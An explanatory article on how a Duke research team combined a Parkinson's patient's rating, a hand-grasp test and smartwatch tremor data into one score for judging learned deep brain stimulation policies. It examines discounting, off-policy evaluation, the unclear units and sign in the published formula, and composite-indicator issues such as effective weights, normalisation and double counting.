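# Combining a patient's rating, a motor test and wearable sensor data into one score for a treatment policy

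## Parkinson's disease, brain stimulation and policies that learn from a score

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which implanted electrodes send small electrical pulses to a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. For most of its history, clinicians have set the pulses to a fixed strength. Newer systems vary the strength from moment to moment, and in 2023 a team at Duke University reported on software that had learned how to vary it. The team scored each treatment session by combining three measures into a single number, which rose with the patient's own rating and the speed of a hand-grasp test and fell with tremor.

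### The disease and the implant

Parkinson's disease gradually kills the brain cells that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to the circuits that control movement. Roughly 1.05 million people in the United States live with it, according to the Duke team's paper *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Tremor, the best-known symptom, is a rhythmic shaking, often of a hand at rest. Bradykinesia is slowness of movement, as when a patient tries to open and close a fist quickly but can only do it slowly. Stiffness and trouble with walking and balance are also common. The mix of symptoms varies a good deal between patients, so a treatment can work well on one person's main complaint and poorly on another's.

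The first treatment for Parkinson's disease is medication, mainly levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. The drugs tend to work less smoothly over time. The US FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for Medtronic's adaptive stimulator notes that "off" periods, when a dose wears off and symptoms return, can begin within two years of starting levodopa. After four to six years, about 40% of patients have dyskinesias, which are involuntary writhing or jerking movements. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is an option for people whose symptoms medication no longer controls well. The FDA approved it for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's symptoms more broadly in 2002.

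A surgeon places the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus, both small brain structures, and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator in the chest. Clinicians then find a suitable pulse strength, called the amplitude, largely by trial and error. With continuous stimulation, the implant delivers pulses at that amplitude day and night.

A patient's symptoms shift with sleep, exercise and the timing of each pill, so a fixed amplitude high enough for the bad hours is more than the patient needs in the good ones. The excess stimulation drains the battery. An implant without a rechargeable battery eventually needs replacing, and replacement surgery is the main source of DBS-related infections (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, 2026). Too much stimulation can also cause dyskinesia, slurred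 speech or problems with gait. In an interview with Hannon for *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (2026), Helen Bronte-Stewart, the Stanford neurologist who led the development of adaptive stimulation with Medtronic, compared constant stimulation to taking two blood pressure drugs and never measuring your blood pressure.

### Beta power as a feedback signal

Adaptive stimulation usually relies on measuring the electrical activity of the neurons around the electrode, which the implant can record through contacts on the same lead that delivers the pulses. In Parkinson's disease this activity often contains an unusually strong rhythm in the beta band, which the Duke team defines as 13 to 35 cycles per second (other groups use slightly different limits). The strength of this rhythm, called beta power, tends to be high when a patient is off medication and falls when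 drugs or stimulation relieve symptoms. When the Duke team switched stimulation off, beta power changed significantly in all four of its patients. Beta power is also convenient because it is available every few seconds, at home and in the clinic, without the patient having to do anything.

Medtronic's commercial system uses simple rules to adjust stimulation based on the signal. In single-threshold mode, stimulation goes up when the signal is above a set level and down when it is below. Dual-threshold mode has an upper and a lower level and leaves the amplitude unchanged when the signal is between them. In both modes, the clinician sets a minimum and a maximum amplitude, and the patient can pause the adaptation, which returns the implant to a fixed setting.

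Beta power is a decent guide to slowness, a somewhat weaker one to stiffness and a poor one to tremor. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that it accounts for only about 17% to 20% of the variation in the severity of motor symptoms across patients. They caution that comparing patients does not show how well the signal follows one patient's symptoms from minute to minute, which is what a controller relies on. Some patients barely have the signal. One large trial found it on both sides of the brain in 65% of participants, while a study of recordings made during surgery found this in only 47% of 91 patients.

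A threshold rule responds to a weak signal in the same way whether the patient is well or the sensor is picking up very little. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient who had long championed the technology described several weeks in which the implant kept dropping to its lowest permitted amplitude, a level suited to sleep. This is one person's experience, but the rule would produce this if beta power were low for any reason other than good health.

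### How far adaptive stimulation had reached patients by 2026

Medtronic has sold the adaptive feature in Japan since May 2020 and in Europe since January 2025. The FDA approved it on 20 February 2025, and a month later a Colorado woman became the first patient in North America to receive it after that approval (UCHealth, *Patient pioneers an innovative adaptive brain stimulation device for Parkinson’s*, 2025). The feature is software already present in Medtronic's Percept implants, so clinicians can switch it on without another operation. By Medtronic's count, more than 40,000 people worldwide had a Percept implant at the time of the US approval (Fierce Biotech, *FDA approves Medtronic’s adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson’s disease*).

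Far fewer patients use it. Florin and Kühn (2026) say adaptive stimulation has entered routine clinical practice, which is true in the sense that a neurologist may now prescribe it outside a trial, but Koeglsperger and colleagues describe uptake as "still at an early stage". Eligibility is one limit. When one centre offered the feature to the first 20 patients who looked suitable at scheduled visits in early 2025, nine proved eligible and tried it, according to *Chronic Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease*. Interest among specialists is high. Of 50 DBS clinicians in India whom Pal, Rajan and colleagues surveyed for *Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson’s disease in India* (2026), 42 already used the implants' brain sensing and 45 intended to adopt adaptive stimulation. However, the researchers had selected experienced programmers, and those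 who intend to adopt it may not do so. Continuous stimulation remains the default for anyone without a reliable signal. The case for adaptive stimulation as a way to save battery power has also weakened somewhat, since a month of home use cut stimulation energy by only 11% to 13%, and sensing itself consumes power.

### Policy, reward and return

Another drawback of threshold rules is that somebody has to tune them for each patient and retune them as the disease and medication change. The Duke team instead tried reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software uses a score to improve its behaviour. The team worked with the Summit RC+S, an investigational Medtronic implant that was also used in the research behind the approved therapy, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*.

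A policy here is the rule a controller uses to choose its next action from its measurements. Every two seconds, the Duke policies took the last 20 seconds of beta power and set the stimulation amplitude as a fraction of the patient's usual continuous setting. A threshold rule is also a policy, but a very simple one written by hand.

After each action the controller receives a reward, a number that is high if the step went well by whatever standard the designers chose. The return is the total over a whole session. Usually the designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. For three steps:

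G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

Here are two policies with invented rewards. Policy A does well straight away and then fades, and policy B starts badly and finishes strongly.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return if γ = 0.9 | Return if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.50 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.14 | 1.50 |

With γ at 0.9, policy B's return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.14, which is higher than A's. With γ at 0.5, the four points at step 3 count as only one, and A's return is much higher than B's. The order flips at a γ of about 0.87. The policies' behavior and the patient's experience are the same in both columns, and only the amount of early relief the designers will give up for later relief has changed.

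Real sessions have many more steps. A ten-minute session with one action every two seconds has 300 steps, and even with a γ of 0.99, the last reward has only about a twentieth of the weight of the first.

Training means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the many ways a session could unfold. In many applications the software learns by trial and error. Little of that is possible with electrodes in a patient's brain, so the Duke team trained its policies mostly between appointments, on recordings from earlier sessions. The first recordings came from a controller that picked amplitudes at random, between a minimum chosen for the patient's safety and the full continuous level. This let the team find out what a range of amplitudes does before training a policy to choose among them.

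### Estimating a policy's return before a patient tries it

This kind of training produces candidate policies faster than a clinic can test them. Each Duke patient came in about once a month. In a day of trials, the team could test two to four learned policies in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, with a session of continuous stimulation between policies for comparison. Over the study, each patient spent between 80 and 119 minutes on the full-sized learned policies (the team also tested compressed versions). Testing a poor policy wastes some of that time and leaves the patient with badly controlled symptoms during the session. Clinicians may also have to justify a new controller before they use it on a patient.

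Off-policy evaluation tries to get around this by using data from other policies to estimate the return a new policy would achieve. Here, that means estimating what would have happened if the new controller had chosen the amplitudes, given what happened when the old controllers chose them.

One family of methods, importance sampling, gives an old session a large weight if the old controller acted as the new policy would have, and little or no weight if it acted differently. This works reasonably well for short sequences but is unreliable for long ones. If the old controller had a one-in-ten chance of choosing the new policy's action at each step, a session that matches for three steps gets a weight of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A stimulation session has hundreds of steps, so a few sessions that match by chance end up determining the whole estimate.

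Gao and colleagues used the other main approach, building a simulator. They fitted a neural network to each patient's past sessions to predict how beta power would respond to a given amplitude, what rewards would follow and how the patient would score at the end. They ran each new policy in the simulator many times and averaged the returns. This let them rank the candidates between visits and take the most promising ones to the next appointment. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the simulator, which has little data to draw on when a new policy does something that no earlier controller did.

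Beta power readings arrive every two seconds, whereas the patient's rating, the grasp test and the overall tremor figure arrive only once, at the end of the session. The team left these three scores out of the training reward because they were so sparse. It still wanted them in the evaluation because they reflect what the patient wants from treatment much more closely than beta power does.

### Why anyone wants a single number

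A doctor reading a chart does not normally add up its entries. The pressure to do so comes from what happens next.

The training software needs a single score because of how it searches. The algorithm makes a small change to the policy, checks whether the expected return rose or fell, and adjusts the policy accordingly. If tremor improves but the patient's rating falls, the change can't be classed as better or worse until somebody has decided how to trade one against the other. Some optimisation methods keep several objectives separate, but they produce a set of policies, and someone must still choose one.

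A clinician has much the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose she has six candidate policies and time to test three. If she has estimates of the patient's rating, grasp speed and tremor under each policy, she can safely drop any policy that another one beats on all three. If the three measures were unrelated, between three and four policies would remain on average, so she would often still have too many to test. In practice the measures probably improve together to some extent, which would leave fewer policies, but she would still have to choose between, for example, one that is better for tremor and another that leaves the patient happier. To rank them, she needs a view on how much each measure matters. She can apply that view case by case, using her judgement and the patient's, or write it down in advance as a formula, which is the only form the software can use.

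The three measures have no common unit. The Duke patients gave their rating as a whole number from 1 to 10. A motion sensor tracked the hand for ten seconds to measure grasp speed in grasps per second. Tremor was the percentage of the session during which a watch classified the shaking as mild or worse. Adding the three together implies that a certain number of rating points makes up for one lost grasp per second, or for tremor during another 10% of the session, and none of the three instruments measures that number.

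## The Duke score: half patient rating, a quarter grasp speed, a quarter tremor

The Duke team published its score twice in 2023, with different weights each time. Both versions used the same three measurements, all taken in short clinic sessions that followed a fixed routine.

### One session in the clinic

On testing days, two of the four patients took a tablet of Sinemet, a levodopa drug, two hours before the first session and another around noon. A third took a single tablet before the first session, and the fourth took a different set of drugs. Morning and afternoon sessions could therefore differ even under the same policy. Gao and colleagues deliberately varied the patients' activity and medication so that the policies would learn from a range of conditions.

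The patient wore an Apple Watch for the whole session. A research tablet ran the policy, because the implant has too little computing power for a large neural network. Every two seconds the implant sent its latest brain recordings to the tablet by radio. The tablet calculated beta power, the policy picked an amplitude, and the tablet sent that amplitude back to the implant. The lowest amplitude the policy could pick was 40% of the clinicians' maximum for one patient and 60% for the other three.

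Near the end of the session, the patient did a ten-second grasp test, opening and closing one hand as fast and as fully as possible. The patient then rated the session, with 10 meaning most satisfied, and the team calculated the tremor figure from the watch data.

The team also ran a few sessions with stimulation switched off, usually for only five minutes to limit discomfort. These sessions tested whether the measures changed when treatment stopped, as they should if they are to be useful for judging treatment. Most changed significantly. The authors do not state whether patients knew which controller was running, which matters most for the patient's rating.

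The four patients were quite different, but all received a score built from the same three parts. Participant 1 had tremor only in episodes, and the team considered this patient's symptoms subtle. Participant 2 had a very large tremor that came back within seconds when stimulation was low. Participant 3's tremor affected the jaw as well as the hands and returned just as fast. Participant 4 also had pronounced tremor, and one electrode configuration could cause involuntary neck movements.

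### How each measurement becomes a number

In the grasp test, the sensor records each moment at which the hand is fully open, and the software takes the average time between one open hand and the next. Grasp frequency is the inverse of that average:

grasp = 1 ÷ [(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ₋₁) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of times the hand opened during the test, t₁ is the time in seconds between the first and second opening, and so on. If every gap lasts half a second, the result is 2 grasps per second. The formula averages the gaps before inverting, so one long hesitation lowers the result considerably. With nine gaps of half a second and one of three seconds, the average gap is 0.75 seconds and the result falls to 1.33. The formula excludes time before the first opening and after the last.

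In the clinical paper, the team used whichever hand best reflected the patient's symptoms. Judging by the patient notes, this was the left hand for participant 1 and the right for the others.

The rating needs no formula, since it is already a number.

For tremor, Apple's movement-disorder software puts the shaking into one of five classes every minute: none, slight, mild, moderate or strong. The tremor score is the share of the session in the top three classes:

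tremor = (time mild + time moderate + time strong) ÷ length of session × 100%

The tremor score treats slight tremor as no tremor, and counts a minute of strong tremor the same as a minute of mild tremor. If each minute gets a single label, the score is also fairly coarse, moving in steps of 20 percentage points for a five-minute session and 5 for a twenty-minute session.

The three numbers cover different stretches of time. The tremor score uses watch data from the whole session, while the grasp test covers only ten seconds of it. The patient rates the session in retrospect and may well give the last few minutes more weight than the tremor score does.

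### Why the team wanted measures from the patient's side

Beta power, the only signal the controller needs, can be a poor guide to how patients feel about their treatment. Gao, Gao and colleagues argued in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023) that the link between the two varies from person to person, as symptoms do. A policy could therefore score well on beta power without the patient noticing any benefit.

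The paper makes the same point with diabetes. Two patients with similar blood sugar may differ in how satisfied they are with a therapy because of their preferences or how active they were that day. A designer can write down a reward for blood sugar in advance but can't easily write one for everything that affects satisfaction, so the alternative is to ask the patient.

They also explain why they asked patients for a rating instead of a comparison. Developers of language models commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a model on those preferences. This is harder in medicine, since a patient can't undergo the same surgery several times and rank the experiences. The argument is weaker for brain stimulation, where a patient can try several policies in a day, as the Duke patients did. A direct rating is still simpler to collect, and it gives a number for every session,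 including the first.

The lead author's dissertation, *Learning for Control and Decision Making toward Medical Autonomy* (Gao, 2024), adds a good practical reason to include patient-side measures. Gao writes that in healthcare, feedback from the people receiving treatment usually carries more weight than the reward the software was trained on, and can determine whether a policy goes into long-term use. This does not establish how much the rating should count relative to the grasp test or the watch.

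### The February version: a bonus on top of the training reward

In the clinical paper of February 2023, the three measurements form an end-of-session reward:

end reward = C₂ × grasp + C₃ × rating − C₄ × tremor

The C's are positive constants that the designers choose. Faster grasping and a higher rating raise the reward, and more tremor lowers it. The team then added this to the discounted training reward, which penalises high beta power and strong stimulation at each step:

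G = end reward + (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The end reward is not multiplied by γ, so it keeps its full weight despite arriving last. The balance between the patient-side measures and the brain signal therefore depends on γ, which the paper specifies only as at least 0 and less than 1.

For participants 2, 3 and 4, the team set all three constants to 10. Take an invented session with 2 grasps per second, a rating of 8 and tremor for 20% of the time. If tremor enters as the fraction 0.2, the end reward is:

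10 × 2 + 10 × 8 − 10 × 0.2 = 98

If it enters as the number 20, the tremor term is −200 and the end reward is −100. The "× 100%" in the tremor formula allows either reading, and the difference is large enough to determine which measure dominates.

Gao and colleagues describe the constants as "balancing the scale" of the three measures. Equal constants can't do that, because they leave each measure on the scale it already had. Either the balancing happened in an earlier step that the paper does not describe, or it didn't happen.

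For participant 1, all three constants were 25. The team reasoned that this patient's symptoms were subtle and that larger constants would better distinguish sufficient from insufficient stimulation. With these constants, the invented session would score 245 instead of 98. The measures keep the same weights relative to one another, so a ranking of policies by the end reward alone would not change. The end reward's weight relative to the training reward becomes two and a half times as large. Random variation in the patient's ratings grows by the same factor, so the larger constants do not help separate a real difference from noise.

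The February totals are therefore not comparable between participant 1 and the others. This did little harm because the team ranked policies separately for each patient.

### The October version: the composite on its own

The October paper drops the training reward from the total. The remaining score, which the authors call the human return, is 50% patient rating, 25% grasp speed and 25% tremor. The authors now treat the sum of the training reward as a separate quantity, the environmental return. They wanted to know whether software could predict the human return from old sessions, and mixing in the training reward would have made this hard to judge.

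Separating the two is a clear improvement, because in the February version a policy could make up for a poor rating by saving energy, and a reader who saw only the total would not know. In the October version, energy use and beta power affect the human return only if they change something that the patient reports or the sensors detect.

The weights also changed, from equal constants for the rating and the grasp test in February to a rating with twice the weight of either other measure in October. The authors do not comment on the change. Whether the rating accounts for half of the result depends on the units of the three measures and how much each one varies.

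The name "human return" slightly overstates how much of this score comes from human judgment. The patient's opinion has half of the nominal weight. The other half comes from a motion sensor and a watch, which record the patient's movements. The authors call all three human feedback.

A policy's published human return is an average over more than ten sessions of at least ten minutes each, so it excludes the clinical paper's five-minute sessions. Averaging makes the figure more reliable but hides any disagreement between the score's components within a session. A policy that patients liked on a day of bad tremor and disliked on a day of little tremor could receive the same average as one that was middling throughout.

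In both versions, the team combined the three measures before predicting anything. The February simulator learned to predict the end reward as one number. The October method spreads the human return backwards over the session's two-second steps so that the discounted shares add up to the total. It also pushes similar steps towards similar shares. Neither method learns how a policy affects tremor or grasp speed separately. If a clinician decided that tremor should count for more, the team would have to recalculate every old score and retrain the software.

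Gao and colleagues note in their conclusion that their work mainly concerns feedback that comes directly from participants. If third parties such as clinicians supplied it, they write, the method might need "non-trivial adaptations" to handle conflicting signals from different sources. But signals can already conflict with a single patient, who may rate a session 9 while the watch records tremor for most of it, or grasp quickly and feel terrible. The October score applies the same three percentages in every such case.

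### What is missing from the description

The October paper describes the human return in two sentences, one in the main text and one in an appendix, and never writes it as an equation. In the paper's other experiment with people, on tutoring software for a university statistics course, the human return is the gain from a test before the lessons to a test after them. The appendix does give the formula for that return, including how it adjusts for the student's starting score.

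The Duke paper on brain stimulation gives no reason for weighting the patient's rating at 50%, grasp speed at 25% and tremor at 25%. It cites no survey of patients, clinical guideline or test of other weights. The choice may have been sensible, but readers have no way to check.

They also do not say whether they put the three measures on a common scale before adding them, which matters a great deal because the units are so different. They report how each hand's grasp speed relates to beta power, but not which hand's speed they used in the score.

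The February formula subtracts tremor, but the October appendix describes a weighted sum of the rating, the grasp speed and the proportion of the session in which the patient displays tremor. Read literally, the appendix adds tremor to the score, so a patient who shook more would receive a higher return. The team almost certainly didn't intend this. They may have subtracted tremor or used the share of the session without it, but the text doesn't favor either reading.

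The results don't settle this. The appendix lists the human return of six policies for each of the four patients, but the column is headed "Human Returns (x10)" with no explanation. The printed figures, which run from 66.20 to 240.47, could be ten times the real returns or a tenth of them.

However, the score cannot have used the measures in their original units and subtracted tremor, because the required grasp speeds would be impossible. Even if the printed figures are ten times too large, the highest return is about 24. A perfect rating contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and tremor contributes at most zero, so grasp speed would have to supply the other 19. At a weight of 0.25, that is 76 grasps per second. The lowest return, 6.62, would still need a perfect rating and more than six grasps per second. Without the tenfold correction, the required speeds are higher still.

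The table applies several readings to the invented session from before, with 2 grasps per second, a rating of 8 and 20% tremor.

| How tremor might enter | Return for the invented session | Can it produce the published figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted as a fraction (0.2) | 4.45 | No |
| Subtracted as a percentage (20) | −0.50 | No |
| Tremor-free fraction added (0.8) | 4.70 | No |
| Tremor-free percentage added (80) | 24.50 | Yes, if they are ten times the returns |
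| Tremor percentage added (20) | 9.50 | Yes, if they are ten times the returns |

The last two rows are arithmetically possible, but so are many others. The team could have rescaled the measures first, or added a constant to keep the returns positive. One of the paper's mathematical results assumes that the human reward is not negative on average. The authors mention shifting returns upwards as an option in a separate experiment with simulated dialogues, but do not say that they did this for the patients. The published figures therefore show that some adjustment was made between the raw measurements and the final score, but not what it was.

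Gao repeats the three sources and percentages in nearly the same words when introducing the human return in the dissertation. Gao again gives no reason for the weights, no common scale and no indication of whether tremor is added or subtracted. The dissertation's list of tables has no counterpart to the tables with the "x10" column.

The original data would be the quickest way to work out the formula, including the sign. A list of the rating, grasp speed, tremor and human return for a few dozen sessions would be enough. In the clinical paper, the team said it planned to release its clinical recordings after finishing a journal article. It supplied code for the prediction method with the October paper.

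## What a weight of 50% means: units, spread and exchange rates

The units that the Duke papers don't specify can determine which of two sessions scores higher. In an invented session A, the patient gives a rating of 8, manages 2.0 grasps per second and has tremor for 10% of the time. In an invented session B, the patient gives a rating of 6, manages 3.0 grasps per second and has tremor for 5% of the time. The patient rated A higher, but B is better on both sensor measurements.

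Under the February formula, with all three constants at 10 and tremor as a fraction, session A scores 20 + 80 − 1 = 99 and session B scores 30 + 60 − 0.5 = 89.5. With tremor as a percentage, A scores 0 and B scores 40, so B ranks higher. Changing the unit of grasp speed also reverses the order. The test lasts ten seconds, so a designer could just as reasonably count grasps per test instead of per second, which gives 20 grasps for A and 30 for B.

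| Units (all constants 10) | Session A | Session B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps per second, tremor as a fraction | 99 | 89.5 | A |
| Grasps per second, tremor as a percentage | 0 | 40 | B |
| Grasps per ten-second test, tremor as a fraction | 279 | 359.5 | B |

The October percentages have the same problem, because a nominal weight of 50% has no definite meaning until the designers fix the units of everything else in the sum. If they apply 50/25/25 to the raw numbers and subtract tremor, A wins by 4.48 to 3.74 when tremor is a fraction, but B wins by 2.5 to 2.0 when it is a percentage.

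### Weights as exchange rates

Once the units are fixed, the weights have a definite meaning. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) studied composite indicators, such as university league tables, which add many measures into one score. They point out that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is a rate of substitution, the amount by which one measure must rise to balance a one-unit fall in another.

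In the February formula with tremor as a fraction, one rating point counts as much as one grasp per second, and one extra rating point would offset a change from no tremor to continuous tremor. With tremor as a percentage, one rating point offsets one percentage point of tremor, which is six seconds of a ten-minute session. Clinicians are unlikely to endorse either rate.

The larger constants for participant 1, 25 instead of 10, do not change these exchange rates, only how much the three measures count relative to the training reward. Gao and colleagues' training reward deducted 1 point for every two-second step with beta power at or above a threshold, plus up to 0.3 points for stimulation. If γ were 0.99, for example, ten minutes of constantly high beta power would reduce the reward by about 95 points. With the constants at 10, a rise in the rating from 1 to 10 would add only 90 points,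 too few to offset that loss, but with the constants at 25, a four-point rise would be enough.

### Effective weight

The exchange rate can't guarantee that the patient's rating accounts for half the difference between high and low scores, though most people who read "50% patient rating" probably assume it does. A component that hardly changes between sessions does little to separate their scores. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a short companion paper by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, describes a group of measures that has half the total weight but contributes little to the index because it varies so little.

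The effective weight of a component captures this influence. It depends on two statistics. The variance of a measure is its average squared distance from its own mean, so it is large when sessions differ a lot. The covariance of two measures is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Then:

effective weight = covariance of (nominal weight × component) with the total ÷ variance of the total

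The components' effective weights add up to 1. If the components are uncorrelated, each one's effective weight is proportional to its squared nominal weight times its variance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the 50/25/25 score uses scales from 0 to 10 for all three measures, with tremor reversed so that 10 means none. The patient nearly always gives a rating of 7 or 8, so the standard deviation of the rating (the square root of its variance) is only 0.5. The standard deviation is 1 for grasp speed and 3 for tremor, which comes and goes. Multiplying each standard deviation by its nominal weight gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Squaring these gives 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.5625, which add up to the variance of the total, 0.6875. The rating accounts for 0.0625 ÷ 0.6875, or 9%, of the variance of the total, and tremor accounts for 82%.

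Correlation also changes the result. In the table, the weights and standard deviations stay the same, and only the correlation between the rating and freedom from tremor varies.

| Correlation of rating with freedom from tremor | Rating | Grasp speed | Tremor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 7% | 74% |
| −0.6 | −11% | 14% | 97% |

The bottom row could describe a patient who dislikes the strong stimulation that suppresses the tremor. The patient rating has a nominal weight of 50%, but its effective weight is negative, so sessions with higher total scores tend to have lower patient ratings.

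Paruolo and colleagues regard negative values as a defect, since a share of the variance should not be below zero. They prefer the "main effect", which is the average fraction by which the variance of the total would fall if a component were held fixed. It is never negative, and it can handle curved relationships, which effective weights can't. But the minus sign is worth keeping when judging a treatment, because the main effect would be 9% for the rating in both the top and bottom rows, hiding the fact that in the bottom row the score and the patient's rating tend to move in opposite directions.

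Their case studies show that a component's influence often differs greatly from its nominal weight. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking, employers' opinions had a nominal weight of 10%, but their share was 24% when Saltelli and colleagues rescaled the main effects to add up to 100%. The ratio of staff to students, the main measure of teaching, had a nominal weight of 20% but a share of 9%. The ranking therefore relied more on opinion than its published weights implied. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income, "little more than cosmetic". The weights of its four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%, but their main effects were similar because the indicators were so strongly correlated.

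The Duke team probably should not have adjusted its weights to give the rating an effective weight of 50%. In the invented example with uncorrelated components, this would take nominal weights of about 68% for the rating, 24% for grasp speed and 8% for tremor. One point of rating would then count as much as eight and a half points of tremor, only because this patient's ratings vary so little. If the patient finds all the policies about equally good and they differ a lot in tremor, tremor probably ought to decide between them. A low effective weight is a problem only if the designers have told readers that the patient's opinion determines half of the result, or if the ratings vary too little to reflect real differences in how the patient feels.

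Sometimes the adjustment isn't possible. For five indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each measure its declared importance. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, so doing better on that measure would lower the total.

Effective weights also depend on which patients and sessions are in the data. The same formula could easily be mostly a tremor score for participants 2 and 3, whose tremor was pronounced, but not for participant 1. Adding a few sessions with stimulation off would raise the effective weight of whichever measure worsens most. The Duke papers do not give the variances and covariances of the three components, so readers can't calculate the effective weights for any of the four patients.

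### Putting the measures on a common scale

The usual remedy for mismatched units is to rescale the measures before adding them, which statisticians call normalisation. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* lists nine methods, three of which are plausible for the Duke score.

Min-max scaling sets the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

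A z-score measures how far a value is from the average, in standard deviations:

z = (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation

An anchored scale replaces the observed extremes with fixed reference points, such as a grasp speed that a clinician considers normal. Whatever the method, a measure like tremor, where more is worse, needs reversing. The Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* includes this reversal in the same step as choosing a scale. The Duke team's October description leaves out that step.

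A drawback of both min-max scaling and z-scores is that a session's score depends on which other sessions are in the data. For example, suppose an invented session C, with a rating of 5, 1.5 grasps per second and 20% tremor, is added to A and B. With min-max scaling and 50/25/25 weights, A scores 75.0 out of 100 and B scores 66.7. The patient then has slurred speech throughout a session D and rates it 1, while grasp speed and tremor are the same as in A. With D in the data, A still scores 75.0, but B rises to 85.7 and now scores higher than A.

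A and B have not changed, but the observed ratings now run from 1 to 8 instead of 5 to 8, so A's two-point lead over B in the rating has shrunk from two thirds of the range to two sevenths. Z-scores also reverse the order, because D increases the standard deviation of the ratings.

| Method | A and B before session D | A and B after session D |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 75.0 and 66.7 | 75.0 and 85.7 |
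| Z-scores | 0.67 and 0.47 | 0.59 and 0.88 |
| Fixed anchors | 73.9 and 70.3 | 73.9 and 70.3 |

The anchors in the last row are 1 to 10 for the rating, 0 to 4 grasps per second for the motor test, and 0% to 100% for tremor.

The pocket guide suggests treating outliers before scaling, for example by winsorisation, which replaces an extreme value with the next highest or lowest one. Raising D's rating from 1 to 5 would put A ahead again, but it would also erase the patient's report of a terrible session, which may be the most important number in the dataset. A method designed for comparing countries may not suit a clinic, where one very bad session can be a reason to drop a policy.

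Z-scores give all the components the same spread, which removes one source of mismatch between nominal and effective weights. But even when the components are uncorrelated, the effective weights are proportional to the squares of the nominal ones, so a 50/25/25 score has effective weights of 67%, 17% and 17%. Z-scores also magnify small differences. If a patient's tremor varies only between 1% and 3% of the session, z-scores give that variation as much weight as another patient's swings between 10% and 80%.

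Anchored scales avoid the reordering, so they suit a treatment study in which patients keep returning and old sessions have to stay comparable with new ones. But choosing the anchors still means choosing an exchange rate. With tremor anchored at 0% and 100%, one rating point is worth about 22 percentage points of tremor. Suppose a clinician objects that this patient never shakes for more than 20% of a session and moves the upper anchor to 20%. One rating point is now worth only about 4.4 percentage points of tremor, and B scores higher than A, 65.3 to 63.9. Both sets of anchors are defensible, and the published weights would be 50/25/25 with either.

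### Double counting

The rating and the tremor figure overlap. A patient who sees their hand shaking will probably give a lower rating as a result, so tremor affects the score through both the watch data and the rating.

Suppose the patient's rating falls by one point for every extra 10% of the session with tremor. If tremor is anchored at 0% and 100%, each extra 10% lowers the combined score by 2.5 points directly and by 5.6 points through the rating. The total drop of 8.1 points is more than three times the drop from the tremor weight alone. The same applies to slowness if the patient notices it.

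Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a university dean who standardises measures of publications, teaching and administrative work to the same variance, then gives them equal weight. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, the effective weight of publications falls from 33% to 23%, while teaching and administration rise to 39% each.

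A high correlation does not prove double counting. The Commission's handbook discusses two measures of businesses' internet readiness, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but they might still measure different things. In the Duke sessions, a well-timed dose of levodopa could improve both grasp speed and tremor. The two would then be correlated even though one reflects slowness and the other shaking, and the designers might well want to count both.

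The overlap between the rating and the sensors is harder to defend. A patient who cares mostly about tremor can already give it a lot of weight when choosing a rating, and the separate tremor term adds the designers' weight on top. One argument for keeping the term is that ratings are noisy and the watch provides a second reading. In that case, the term serves as a correction to the patient's report, and the designers should base its weight on how unreliable the report is rather than on how much tremor matters to the patient.

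### When adding is legitimate

Even with perfect units and no overlap, a weighted sum can represent a patient's preferences only if the value of a change in one component doesn't depend on the levels of the others. For example, an extra grasp per second has to be worth the same to a patient with no tremor as to one who shakes constantly. This condition comes from multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in the 1970s.

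Consider a patient who wants to button a shirt. While tremor is severe, faster grasping is worthless, because the patient can't manage the buttons at any speed. Once the tremor has gone, speed is useful. Suppose these numbers show how much each outcome is worth to the patient:

| | Slow grasp | Fast grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Severe tremor | 0 | 0 |
| Little tremor | 60 | 100 |

Fast grasping is worth 0 points in the top row and 40 in the bottom row. An additive score gives it the same number of points in both rows, so no choice of weights can reproduce the table. A compromise of 20 points would give a policy too much credit for speed in the top row, where the patient can't use it, and too little in the bottom row, where the patient can.

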